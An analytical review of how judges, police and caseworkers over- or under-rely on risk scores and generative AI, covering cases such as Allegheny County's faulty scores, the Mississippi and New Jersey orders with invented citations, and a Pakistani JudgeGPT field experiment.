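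In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This selectivity offers some protection against bad advice, because officers will tend to reject recommendations they sense are wrong, but it does not help when the officer and the software are wrong in the same way. For example, software trained on records of past police decisions might reproduce an officer's own prejudice, and the officer would then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

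### Child-welfare screeners who caught faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials notice wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on government records about the family. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home reached 18, workers could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

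For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores. Most of the errors were small, but some put a case on the wrong side of the threshold for mandatory investigation.

Despite the fault, workers avoided many errors of omission because they noticed dangerous cases that the software had failed to flag. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. The families whose score was too low also turned out to need help more often. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others.

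The workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have been marked. So they resisted some false alarms, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval, but still investigated most of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since even a correct score is only an estimate and the caller may have described something serious.

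The workers in Allegheny County did use the software, so ignoring it altogether can't explain why they seemed good at catching its mistakes. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before they had it and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to other information. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a system that the fault had not affected. They had also learned to do the job without a score. Someone hired after 2016 might never acquire that skill, and we cannot tell from the study whether newer workers would have caught the same errors.

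Training may also have helped the West Point cadets, future army officers whom *What is Human in Judgment?* compares with the general public. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The gap remained after adjustment for the cadets' better practice scores. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar, so training may not explain the gap.

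In the same experiment, both groups were reported to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly every such trial, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and so had no reason to change their answer, would then count as having rejected the advice.

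### What makes over-reliance more likely

The contrast between Allegheny County and ICE suggests several causes of over-reliance, though no field study has isolated any of them.

A person can catch a wrong score only by having independent information that conflicts with it. Hotline workers had the call and the original records. Dane County's commissioners have a police affidavit and hear from lawyers on both sides. But a Kentucky judge in 2011 relied on a phone call from an officer in the office that calculated the risk level. If the officer had missed a pending charge, both the risk level and the officer's account of the defendant would have been wrong, and the judge would have had no easy way to find out.

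**Workload.** De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research finding that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. Judges under pressure already simplify. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they set bail by weighing many factors, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A busy judge may treat a tool's recommendation the same way. Whether that makes decisions worse depends on whether the tool is a better guide than the prosecutor. Kentucky's phone calls and Dane County's hearings both took only minutes, so comparing them reveals little about what judges would do with more time.

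*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who checks a hundred recommendations and finds nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully. Improving a tool can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making people less likely to catch those that remain.

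Supervision can discourage overrides in both directions, but its effect depends on what supervisors do. In Allegheny County, workers left about a third of flagged cases uninvestigated, even though they needed approval to do so. At ICE, supervisors increasingly reversed releases. An approval step deters overrides less when the supervisor is willing to listen to the worker's reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite laboratory research that found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, and they note that this may apply to elected judges. In Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky, however, fear of blame makes a recommendation more attractive. Both can be true, depending on what judges must answer for. A judge who must explain every bad outcome, including those where the tool was wrong, has a reason to check its advice. But if judges must answer only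 when they depart from the tool, following it is safer for them even when the file contains evidence that it is wrong.

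## Generative AI in judges' research and drafting

A risk score usually comes with one recommendation, which the judge follows or rejects. A draft order from a language model may contain a hundred statements about the facts, the parties and the law. A judge might correct three of them, keep the rest and fail to notice that an important argument is missing. Within a single paragraph, a judge can over-rely on the draft by keeping a statement that is wrong and under-rely on it by discarding or redoing work that was right.

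### What a judge has to check

Researchers can rarely calculate the two rates of appropriate reliance for a generated draft because the judge, like a bail commissioner who has the score from the start, has no unaided answer to compare with the draft. There is also often no single right answer, since two competent judges can reach the same result by different reasoning.

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch because anyone can look them up. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, point out that AI tools with access to a legal database can reduce the risk of fake cases, but other mistakes, such as misdescribing what a court decided, are harder to eliminate. Someone has to read the decision to catch such a mistake. Misleading emphasis is even harder to detect. A summary of a police file may leave out the one witness who contradicted the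 victim even though every sentence in it is true, and the judge can discover the omission only by reading the file it was meant to replace.

Checking can therefore take nearly as long as writing. Suppose a judge needs five hours to write an order, and a tool instantly produces a draft with 20 citations. If it takes 12 minutes to read each cited case, a full check takes four hours and saves only one. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the draft contains at least one bad citation is

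$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

A judge who checks only ten of the twenty citations in a draft saves three hours, but about 18% of orders checked this way will still contain an error among the other ten. The partial check finds nothing wrong in 82% of drafts, so the judge has little reason to check more next time.

In many chambers, a law clerk does research and drafting for the judge. When the clerk uses an AI tool, the judge reads what looks like the clerk's own work and trusts it accordingly. If the clerk doesn't mention AI, the judge has no particular reason to look for the mistakes that language models make.

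### Two federal orders with invented content

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

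The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, refused to restore the first version to the docket, and called the mistakes clerical. In October, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025), listed the errors in a letter to Wingate. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. He said chambers had then docketed an early draft by mistake.

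A similar failure happened in New Jersey three weeks before Wingate's order. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. Defence lawyers later told the court that his opinion attributed to the defendants statements they had never made, and quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions. According to Grassley's summary of their letter, the opinion also said that motions to dismiss had failed in cases where the courts had granted them. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. As in Mississippi, an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review.

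| Check | Mississippi | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers' rule against AI | Wingate mentioned none | Verbal ban, which the intern broke |
| Person using the tool | Clerk left invented parties and quotations in the draft | Intern's research put false quotations and outcomes in the draft |
| Internal review and citation check | Did not happen before docketing | Did not happen before docketing |
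| Opposing lawyers | Reported errors after 2 days | Reported errors after 22 days |
| Corrected decision | Still cited a nonexistent case | Reached the same result as the first |

The think tank R Street Institute treats both episodes as examples of automation bias. That is only partly right on the judges' own account, because somebody posted the wrong document and nobody in chambers had decided to trust the finished draft. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it was posted. The clerk and the intern may also have checked less carefully, and left errors in place, because they expected a later citation check to catch them.

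An accidental posting can't explain why the corrected Mississippi order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025, and looking it up would have taken a minute or two. Chambers seem to have fixed the errors that the state's lawyers had listed without rechecking the rest.

Wingate later issued an injunction that blocked the law while the case went on, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. At the hearing, a judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case to a different judge. In the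 opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

The AI errors were only one reason for the decision. Robinson notes that the court also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. The appeals judges could read the original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" that they had.

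It is unclear whether the invented material changed either judge's mind. Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit in his corrected opinion, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The false quotations may never have affected the result, or Neals may have found it hard to reconsider a conclusion he had already published.

These two orders are also an unusual sample of AI errors. In each case, lawyers for the losing side recognised false statements about their own case, such as who had sued the state of Mississippi. A party without a lawyer might have missed a false citation, and if an AI summary misleads a judge before a hearing, the parties may never see the summary. Courts therefore learn mostly about errors that are easy to spot in published text, much as bail courts learn about mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

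Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft. The printouts should expose another nonexistent case like *Cousins*. They would expose misstated outcomes like those in the New Jersey opinion only if somebody read them, and they would not reveal a relevant case that the draft left out.

Neals put his ban in writing. A written rule is clearer, but it may not prevent secret use, since the intern had also broken a strict law school policy. A ban also gives up any useful help the tools offer. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, David Kemp of Rutgers Law School calls the idea that interns can't use AI a "knee-jerk reaction" and would rather teach students when to use it.

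### How many federal judges use AI

In December 2025 Jaitley and colleagues sent a survey to 502 judges chosen at random from the 1,738 active federal judges in four types of court, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The most common tool was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw, which 38% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29%.

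The share of non-users depends on the question. When asked about each tool by name, 38% of the judges said they had never used any of them. When asked what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of the judges who chose that answer had earlier reported using a tool, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot or use AI very little. Some may also not think of an AI feature inside a familiar database as AI.

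Of the 110 judges surveyed, 30% used AI for research, the most common use, and 15.5% used it to review documents. Only two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five said it informed their decisions, and two said they used it to "make decisions", a phrase the survey did not define.

The response rate was 22%, and only six appeals court judges replied. Even if the respondents were a random subset of the sample, the margin of error on the 62% figure would be about 9 percentage points. They probably were not a random subset, since judges with a strong interest in AI, or strong objections to it, had more reason to answer. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%.

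The figures for staff are even less certain. Judges reported that someone other than the judge used AI for legal research in 40% of chambers, but several said they did not know what their staff did. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to overlook such use than to report use that did not happen. Neals, for example, would presumably have answered in June 2025 that nobody in his chambers used AI for research, because he had forbidden it. In the survey, 20% of judges formally prohibited staff from using AI and 24% had no official policy.

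Judges may avoid using AI for reasons other than algorithm aversion. One judge wanted to use the AI features in legal databases but did not yet have permission, and others said their courts had given them no approved tools. Another judge let clerks try an AI research product, then banned AI for research and decisions because the whole team thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Whether the ban was under-reliance depends on how accurate the product was on that judge's cases, which the survey did not measure.

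### A field experiment in Pakistan

A survey can't show what happens to judges' work when a court system gives them an AI tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested this with Pakistan's judiciary by randomly assigning 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to the tool | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
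| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The tool, JudgeGPT, was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asked a question, it searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and passed the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer cited them in footnotes that the judge could open. The footnotes make citations much easier to check, but a keyword search can still miss an important case, and the model can misread a passage.

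The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check answers against the sources.

Targeted training increased judges' use of the tool far more than generic training did. Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those with generic training sent only 25 more. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because about four-fifths of the targeted group took their course months before the other groups. Forty weeks after assignment, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and those with generic training fewer than 50, which is consistent with the fourfold increase Mehmood and colleagues report.

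The control group had no access to JudgeGPT, but 55% of control judges described themselves in the follow-up survey as frequent users of generative AI. The experiment therefore compares a custom tool and training with whatever judges were already using on their own.

### How training changed what judges asked

Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In the remaining fifth, judges delegated work closer to the decision itself, asking the tool to assess which outcome was right, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them.

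The targeted course led judges to use AI more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, than generic training did. The course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Checking an answer to an open question may take an hour of research, while a judge can compare reworded text with the original in seconds.

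This seems a promising way to reduce over-reliance because judges ask for fewer things that are hard to check, so it works even if they are no better at spotting mistakes. The case for summaries is weaker, because a judge must still read the document to know whether the summary has left out a crucial fact. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless describe summaries as a low-risk use.

### Did courts resolve more cases?

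Pakistan's court records count cases by district and not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. They compared districts according to the share of judges who had received targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{cases}_{it} = \beta \times \text{share}_i \times \text{after}_t + \text{district}_i + \text{year}_t$$

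where $\text{after}_t$ is 1 in 2024 and 0 in earlier years. The last two terms allow for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected the whole country. The reported results imply that $\beta$ is about 9,240. In a district with the median share of trained judges, 20%, this means 0.2 × 9,240 = 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

That is a surprisingly large effect. If the fifth of judges who were trained had average caseloads and produced the whole increase themselves, each would have had to resolve almost a third more cases. The average participating judge decides 115 cases a month, so that is about 36 extra cases a month, yet each judge sent the tool about five prompts a week. One good template might speed up dozens of routine orders, and trained judges may have passed useful ideas to colleagues. But something else may also have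 changed in those districts in 2024.

Random assignment only partly rules out that possibility. Participation was voluntary, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many of its judges signed up. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with higher and lower shares looked similar beforehand, and the result remained when they left out one region at a time. But they had only one year of data after the training began, so the evidence for an effect on cases is weaker than the evidence for an effect on how judges used the tool.

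### Why fewer appeals don't rule out misplaced trust

To check whether judges worked faster by accepting wrong answers from AI, Mehmood and colleagues examined appeals and the quality of written opinions. They found no deterioration in either.

Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by about 0.15 when the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points. This decline is less than 1% of the average rate, and it was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear in the records.

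Even complete data on appeals would not measure judges' over-reliance on AI. A losing party appeals only if it can afford to and thinks it has a chance. If an AI tool leads a judge to overlook a relevant precedent, the party may not know of that precedent either. A fluent opinion might also discourage an appeal against a wrong result.

The evidence on writing comes from about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through their courses. As expected, the treated judges' later opinions contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. A GPT model assessed quality by comparing opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group.

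A GPT model might favour prose that another GPT model helped to write. However, the model's choices matched the combined assessment of two experienced Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%). But the comparison covered clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. A well-written opinion can score highly on all four while relying on testimony that no witness gave, and a reader would have to check the case file to notice.

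Under-reliance is just as hard to detect. If a judge ignored a correct answer from JudgeGPT and spent an afternoon reaching the same conclusion, the usage data would show only that the judge had sent one prompt. We could learn more about checking from records of how often judges opened the footnotes, though a judge can open a source without reading it carefully.

### Experiments with AI-written legal text

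In an experiment in *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find information in legal complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) and judge the complaints' quality. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages highlighted by AI, and others saw both or neither.

Highlighting cut the time needed by about 30% without reducing the measured quality of the work. Summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both kinds of help were faster than those with none, but slower than those with highlighting alone. This may be because a highlight points the reader to the original words, while a summary adds another text to read and compare. However, a reader in a hurry may skip an important passage that the software left unmarked.

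Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for correctness and writing quality. With one kind of highlighting, the time per document fell from 148 to 83 seconds, and the reviewers said they trusted the summaries more. These results could mean either that highlighting helped them verify the text faster or that it made them verify less.

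Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some participants an accurate draft and others the same draft with planted errors, such as an invented quotation, a misstated outcome or a missing precedent. The share of planted errors that participants left in place would measure over-reliance, and the amount of accurate text they needlessly replaced would measure under-reliance. Researchers could also record how long participants took, to see whether a method that catches more errors takes too much time for the tool to be worth using.

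One federal judge who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues said that a clerk had finished a legal memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the result can't be generalised. The clerk had already done the research, which protected the judge from relying on the AI memo but also meant that the tool saved no work.

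## Changing what the judge sees and when

A law clerk who has already researched a question can recognise fake cases in an AI memo about it. Courts could give judges similar protection by having them reach a provisional decision before seeing a tool's advice. They could also show judges less of the advice, explain it, attach warnings to it or train judges to recognise where it fails. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but mainly on lay people, and have studied over-reliance more closely than under-reliance.

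### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who sees a tool's rating first may treat it as a starting point and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Many public bodies show officials the rating first. In Catalonia, for example, software called RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time.

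In a simulation of this procedure, 150 lay people from Spain each read about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. About half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgment on a new screen. The others gave their own judgment first.

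| | Advice first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: own judgment right | 37% | 66% |
| Wrong advice: right after confirming or changing it | 34% | 43% |
| Wrong advice: accepted it | 20% | 14% |
| Right advice: own judgment right in both cases | 63% | 35% |

The 66% comes from participants who had not yet seen any advice on the case, so it is not strong support for deciding first. Comparing it with the 37% shows that wrong advice damages people's judgment, and the last row suggests that right advice improves it. The order made no significant difference to the final decision, which is the one that affects a defendant. Of the 49 people who had judged the third case correctly by themselves, at least 17 gave up that answer after seeing the wrong advice.

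Few of them adopted the AI's answer outright. In the group that judged first, 42 people gave a wrong final answer, and 32 of those chose "medium". Judges setting bail can make similar compromises, such as requiring a small cash sum from someone who should have been released on a signed promise to return to court.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the witness statements suggested innocence but the AI had rated guilt as likely, people who had seen that rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among people who had not. Correct advice made no significant difference this time. The order again had little effect on the decisions people made while they could see the wrong advice. Of those who judged first, 31% got all three cases with wrong advice right, compared with 30% of those who saw the advice first.

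Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Green and Chen (2019), people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested. Those who made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterward were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first or not at all. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, although some still did.

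The order may matter for AI-generated summaries too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced readers most when they came first, and much less once people had read reviews themselves. A judge could read the police affidavit before the summary of the file, though reading the whole file first would cancel out the time the summary saves.

Agudo and colleagues would go further and use the tool as a second opinion. The official would decide alone, the software would then flag possible mistakes, and another person or a committee would resolve any disagreement. That would be expensive in a bail court. In Dane County, commissioners who had not seen the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in 30% of cases, and someone else would have to review each of those.

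### Can a first answer cause under-reliance?

People often defend an answer once they have given it, so a judge who has written "release" may be slower to accept a correct warning from the AI. Agudo and colleagues analysed responses to the AI's assessment only when it was wrong, so their results do not rule this out.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. They did so in only a minority of cases. Paying them for accuracy did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. Agudo and colleagues suspect that participants were reluctant to switch partly because they had answered first. The program's known error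 rate may also explain their reluctance, and someone who predicts as well as the program has little reason to switch.

Having judges decide before they see the advice could cause more errors than it prevents, even if it makes them only slightly more stubborn. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and judges would otherwise follow it every time. If deciding first makes them reject 30% of the wrong advice, they avoid 6 errors. If it also makes them reject 10% of the right advice, they add 8. To break even, they must reject wrong advice at four times the rate they reject right advice, or nine times if the tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. The same arithmetic applies to any measure that makes judges more sceptical, though a court that considers one kind of error worse would need a different ratio.

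Green and Chen's result suggests that the balance can be favourable, since they measured accuracy across good and bad estimates together. But people giving an estimate from 0 to 100 can move part of the way towards the algorithm's, while judges deciding whether to release or detain someone cannot. We still lack a test that gives judges right and wrong advice in both orders and compares their final decisions.

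### A score without a recommendation

A court could also give judges the risk score without the recommendation. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions in Kentucky even though the predictions stayed the same, so removing them would presumably matter too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a research review which found that automation bias tends to increase when a system tells people what to do rather than only supporting their analysis.

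Leaving out the recommendation also removes one source of apparent under-reliance, because a judge who accepts the prediction but thinks the local framework too harsh no longer has to override anything. But the judge also loses help in deciding how much risk justifies detention, which the score alone doesn't settle. Two judges who see the same 4 out of 6 may set different thresholds. If the recommendation was better than the judges' own habits, as it probably was for Kentucky's lowest-risk defendants, removing it will bring back some mistakes.

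A score can also imply a recommendation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed judges who use the PSA. One judge described accepting the result at either end of the scale and examining the individual risk factors only in the middle. Hiding the recommendation would change little for that judge when the score is very high or very low.

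### Advice that stays silent in borderline cases

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer a mathematical argument for sometimes withholding advice. They assume that a recommendation gives a judge useful information but also makes an error worse for the judge if the judge disagreed with the recommendation, much as in Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky.

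Let $c_D$ be the harm of detaining a harmless person, $c_R$ the harm of releasing someone who offends, and $p$ the judge's estimate of the risk after taking the advice into account. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of $p \times c_R$, and detention has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times c_D$. The judge should release the defendant when the first is no larger than the second, which gives a cutoff for $p$. If advice to detain adds a personal cost $\Delta$ to a mistaken release, the judge's cutoff falls:

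$$\text{best cutoff} = \frac{c_D}{c_D + c_R} \qquad \text{cutoff after advice to detain} = \frac{c_D}{c_D + c_R + \Delta}$$

If both harms equal 1, the best cutoff is 50%. An extra loss of 2 lowers it to 25% whenever the tool recommends detention. The judge then detains a person with an estimated risk of 40%, although that estimate already includes everything the judge learned from the recommendation.

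To see the effect on errors, McLaughlin and Spiess use an artificial example in which judge and algorithm each know half the story. The judge sees a danger signal in the courtroom and the algorithm sees another in the records. Each signal can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its own signal is above one half. In a second version it gives no recommendation when its signal is in the middle third. With the costs above, the example produces these error rates:

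| What the judge receives | All wrong decisions | Needless detentions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Release or detain, no extra cost | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Release or detain, extra cost | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Release, detain or silence, no extra cost | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Release, detain or silence, extra cost | 9.0% | 5.9% |

Having the tool stay silent in borderline cases helps even a judge who doesn't worry about contradicting it, because three possible messages carry more information than two. Silence cuts errors by about 4 percentage points for that judge and by about 5 for a judge who does worry. In the borderline cases, the worried judge can use what happened in the courtroom without fear of contradicting the tool.

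The model also supports recommending detention less often if judges defer too much to recommendations to detain. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the decision the algorithm should make if it acted alone. If judges already see the full risk score, an explicit recommendation adds no information, so in the model it can only distort their decisions.

Hiding a score is harder to justify than declining to make a recommendation, because it takes information away. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding scores near the cutoff can still improve decisions if the extra cost is large enough, but a judge who would have used the score sensibly does worse without it. They assume that judges interpret advice correctly and never discount it out of dislike for algorithms. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, may not fit that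 description.

Judges would also have to interpret a missing score correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that judges treat it as a medium score, but under the rule learned from the Dane County data, it would suggest a low one.

### Explanations that judges ignored

An explanation could reduce both errors if it helped a judge recognise which advice to trust. Yacoby and colleagues tested one kind, the counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to a defendant's record that would have altered the tool's recommendation. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest scale for anyone aged 22 or younger. If a 22-year-old's recommendation would be more lenient at 23, a judge could ask whether a one-year difference in age should matter so much in this case.

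Eight sitting judges from two US states took part, all from districts that use the PSA. In video interviews of about an hour, they read realistic but invented cases and talked through each decision. They then saw the explanation and could change their minds. At first, all eight thought the hypothetical changes in the explanations were real. One judge saw an explanation that changed two missed hearings to one, and asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Others were puzzled that the same person seemed to have become both more and less risky.

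Once the judges understood that nothing had changed, they ignored the explanations. The researchers gave the last four judges a longer, interactive introduction with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of them could then explain it back correctly, but they still ignored it. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that this is because legal training teaches lawyers to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. A counterfactual explanation changes the defendant's past to show something about the model, and the judges saw no reason to decide a hypothetical defendant's case.

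One judge could imagine using it when a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps. The judge would then question the PSA's calculations or ask the lawyers at the hearing about the circumstances behind that factor.

The study could not measure either error, because the invented cases had no right answers. The judges had also committed to a decision before they saw each explanation, so some may have been reluctant to change it. Still, eight out of eight is a consistent result, and the initial misunderstanding is alarming because a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone for it.

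Several of the judges interviewed relied mainly on the charge and the risk factors and paid less attention to the scores. One said of the panel listing the facts, "the blue box is more interesting to me". A plain list of the facts behind a score may therefore be the most useful explanation for a bail hearing. If the list shows that the tool counted a missed hearing in March, for example, the defence lawyer can say that another man with the same name missed it.

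### Do explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

Lay people do respond to explanations, but often in an unhelpful way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions but hardly changed their accuracy. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, perhaps because a fluent argument can make a wrong answer sound as good as a right one.

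The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were more favourable. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a modest fall in under-reliance, and people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them. But the margin of error for wrong advice is wide enough to include a rise in over-reliance that would cancel the benefit.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A lawyer can check a list of recorded convictions against the file in a minute, but to check a paragraph arguing that the defendant's "pattern of instability" makes flight likely, the judge would have to reassess the whole case.

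*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who trusted the system more used its explanations more often, while people who consulted the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. These are only correlations, and the one with explanations was weak. Reading the evidence may make people more cautious, or cautious people may be more likely to read it.

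A confidence level is shorter than an explanation and shows the judge more directly which advice to doubt. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reliance rose significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence level, while textual explanations left reliance roughly stable. More reliance helps only if the advice is right, so a court would need to check that the tool is right more often when its stated confidence is high.

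### Forced reflection

Safety procedures in medicine and aviation sometimes interrupt people on purpose. A doctor may have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first. Designers of AI tools have borrowed this idea for cognitive forcing functions, which make users wait, give their own answer or state their reasons before they can accept the tool's advice.

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing to wide attention in 2021 with their food experiment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that their participants often disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them frustrating or cumbersome. A commissioner with a few minutes per hearing would probably look for a way around such a design.

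In the later study closest to bail, which had 373 participants, *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures did particularly little for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Reflection probably works best where the person already has the information needed to catch the mistake. A person can find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate by looking at the plate again, but thinking longer about a patient may not reveal whether that patient will become violent.

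Breaking a decision into steps can also increase under-reliance. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through a problem in several steps and could see the AI's intermediate answers. This helped in hard tasks where the advice was misleading. But people who made a mistake at an intermediate step could then reject a correct final answer, because the extra work had made them more confident in their own first answer, even when it was wrong. A judge who misreads one entry in a criminal record could likewise reject a sound risk score.

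*Adjust for Trust* (2025) explores whether AI assistance should vary with the user's current trust, on the hypothesis that people rely on AI too much when their trust is high and too little when it is low. A judge who had accepted every recommendation that month might have to pause and reflect, while one who had rejected them all would not. This makes sense in principle, because a forced pause would give a sceptical judge another reason to ignore the tool. But past agreement is a poor measure of trust if the judge would have reached most of the same decisions without the tool.

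### Machines that question the judge

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two more targeted kinds of friction. They distinguish a person who follows a system without looking at the evidence against it from one who has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. A prompt to check the file might help the first person, but the second has already checked it and trusts the system more.

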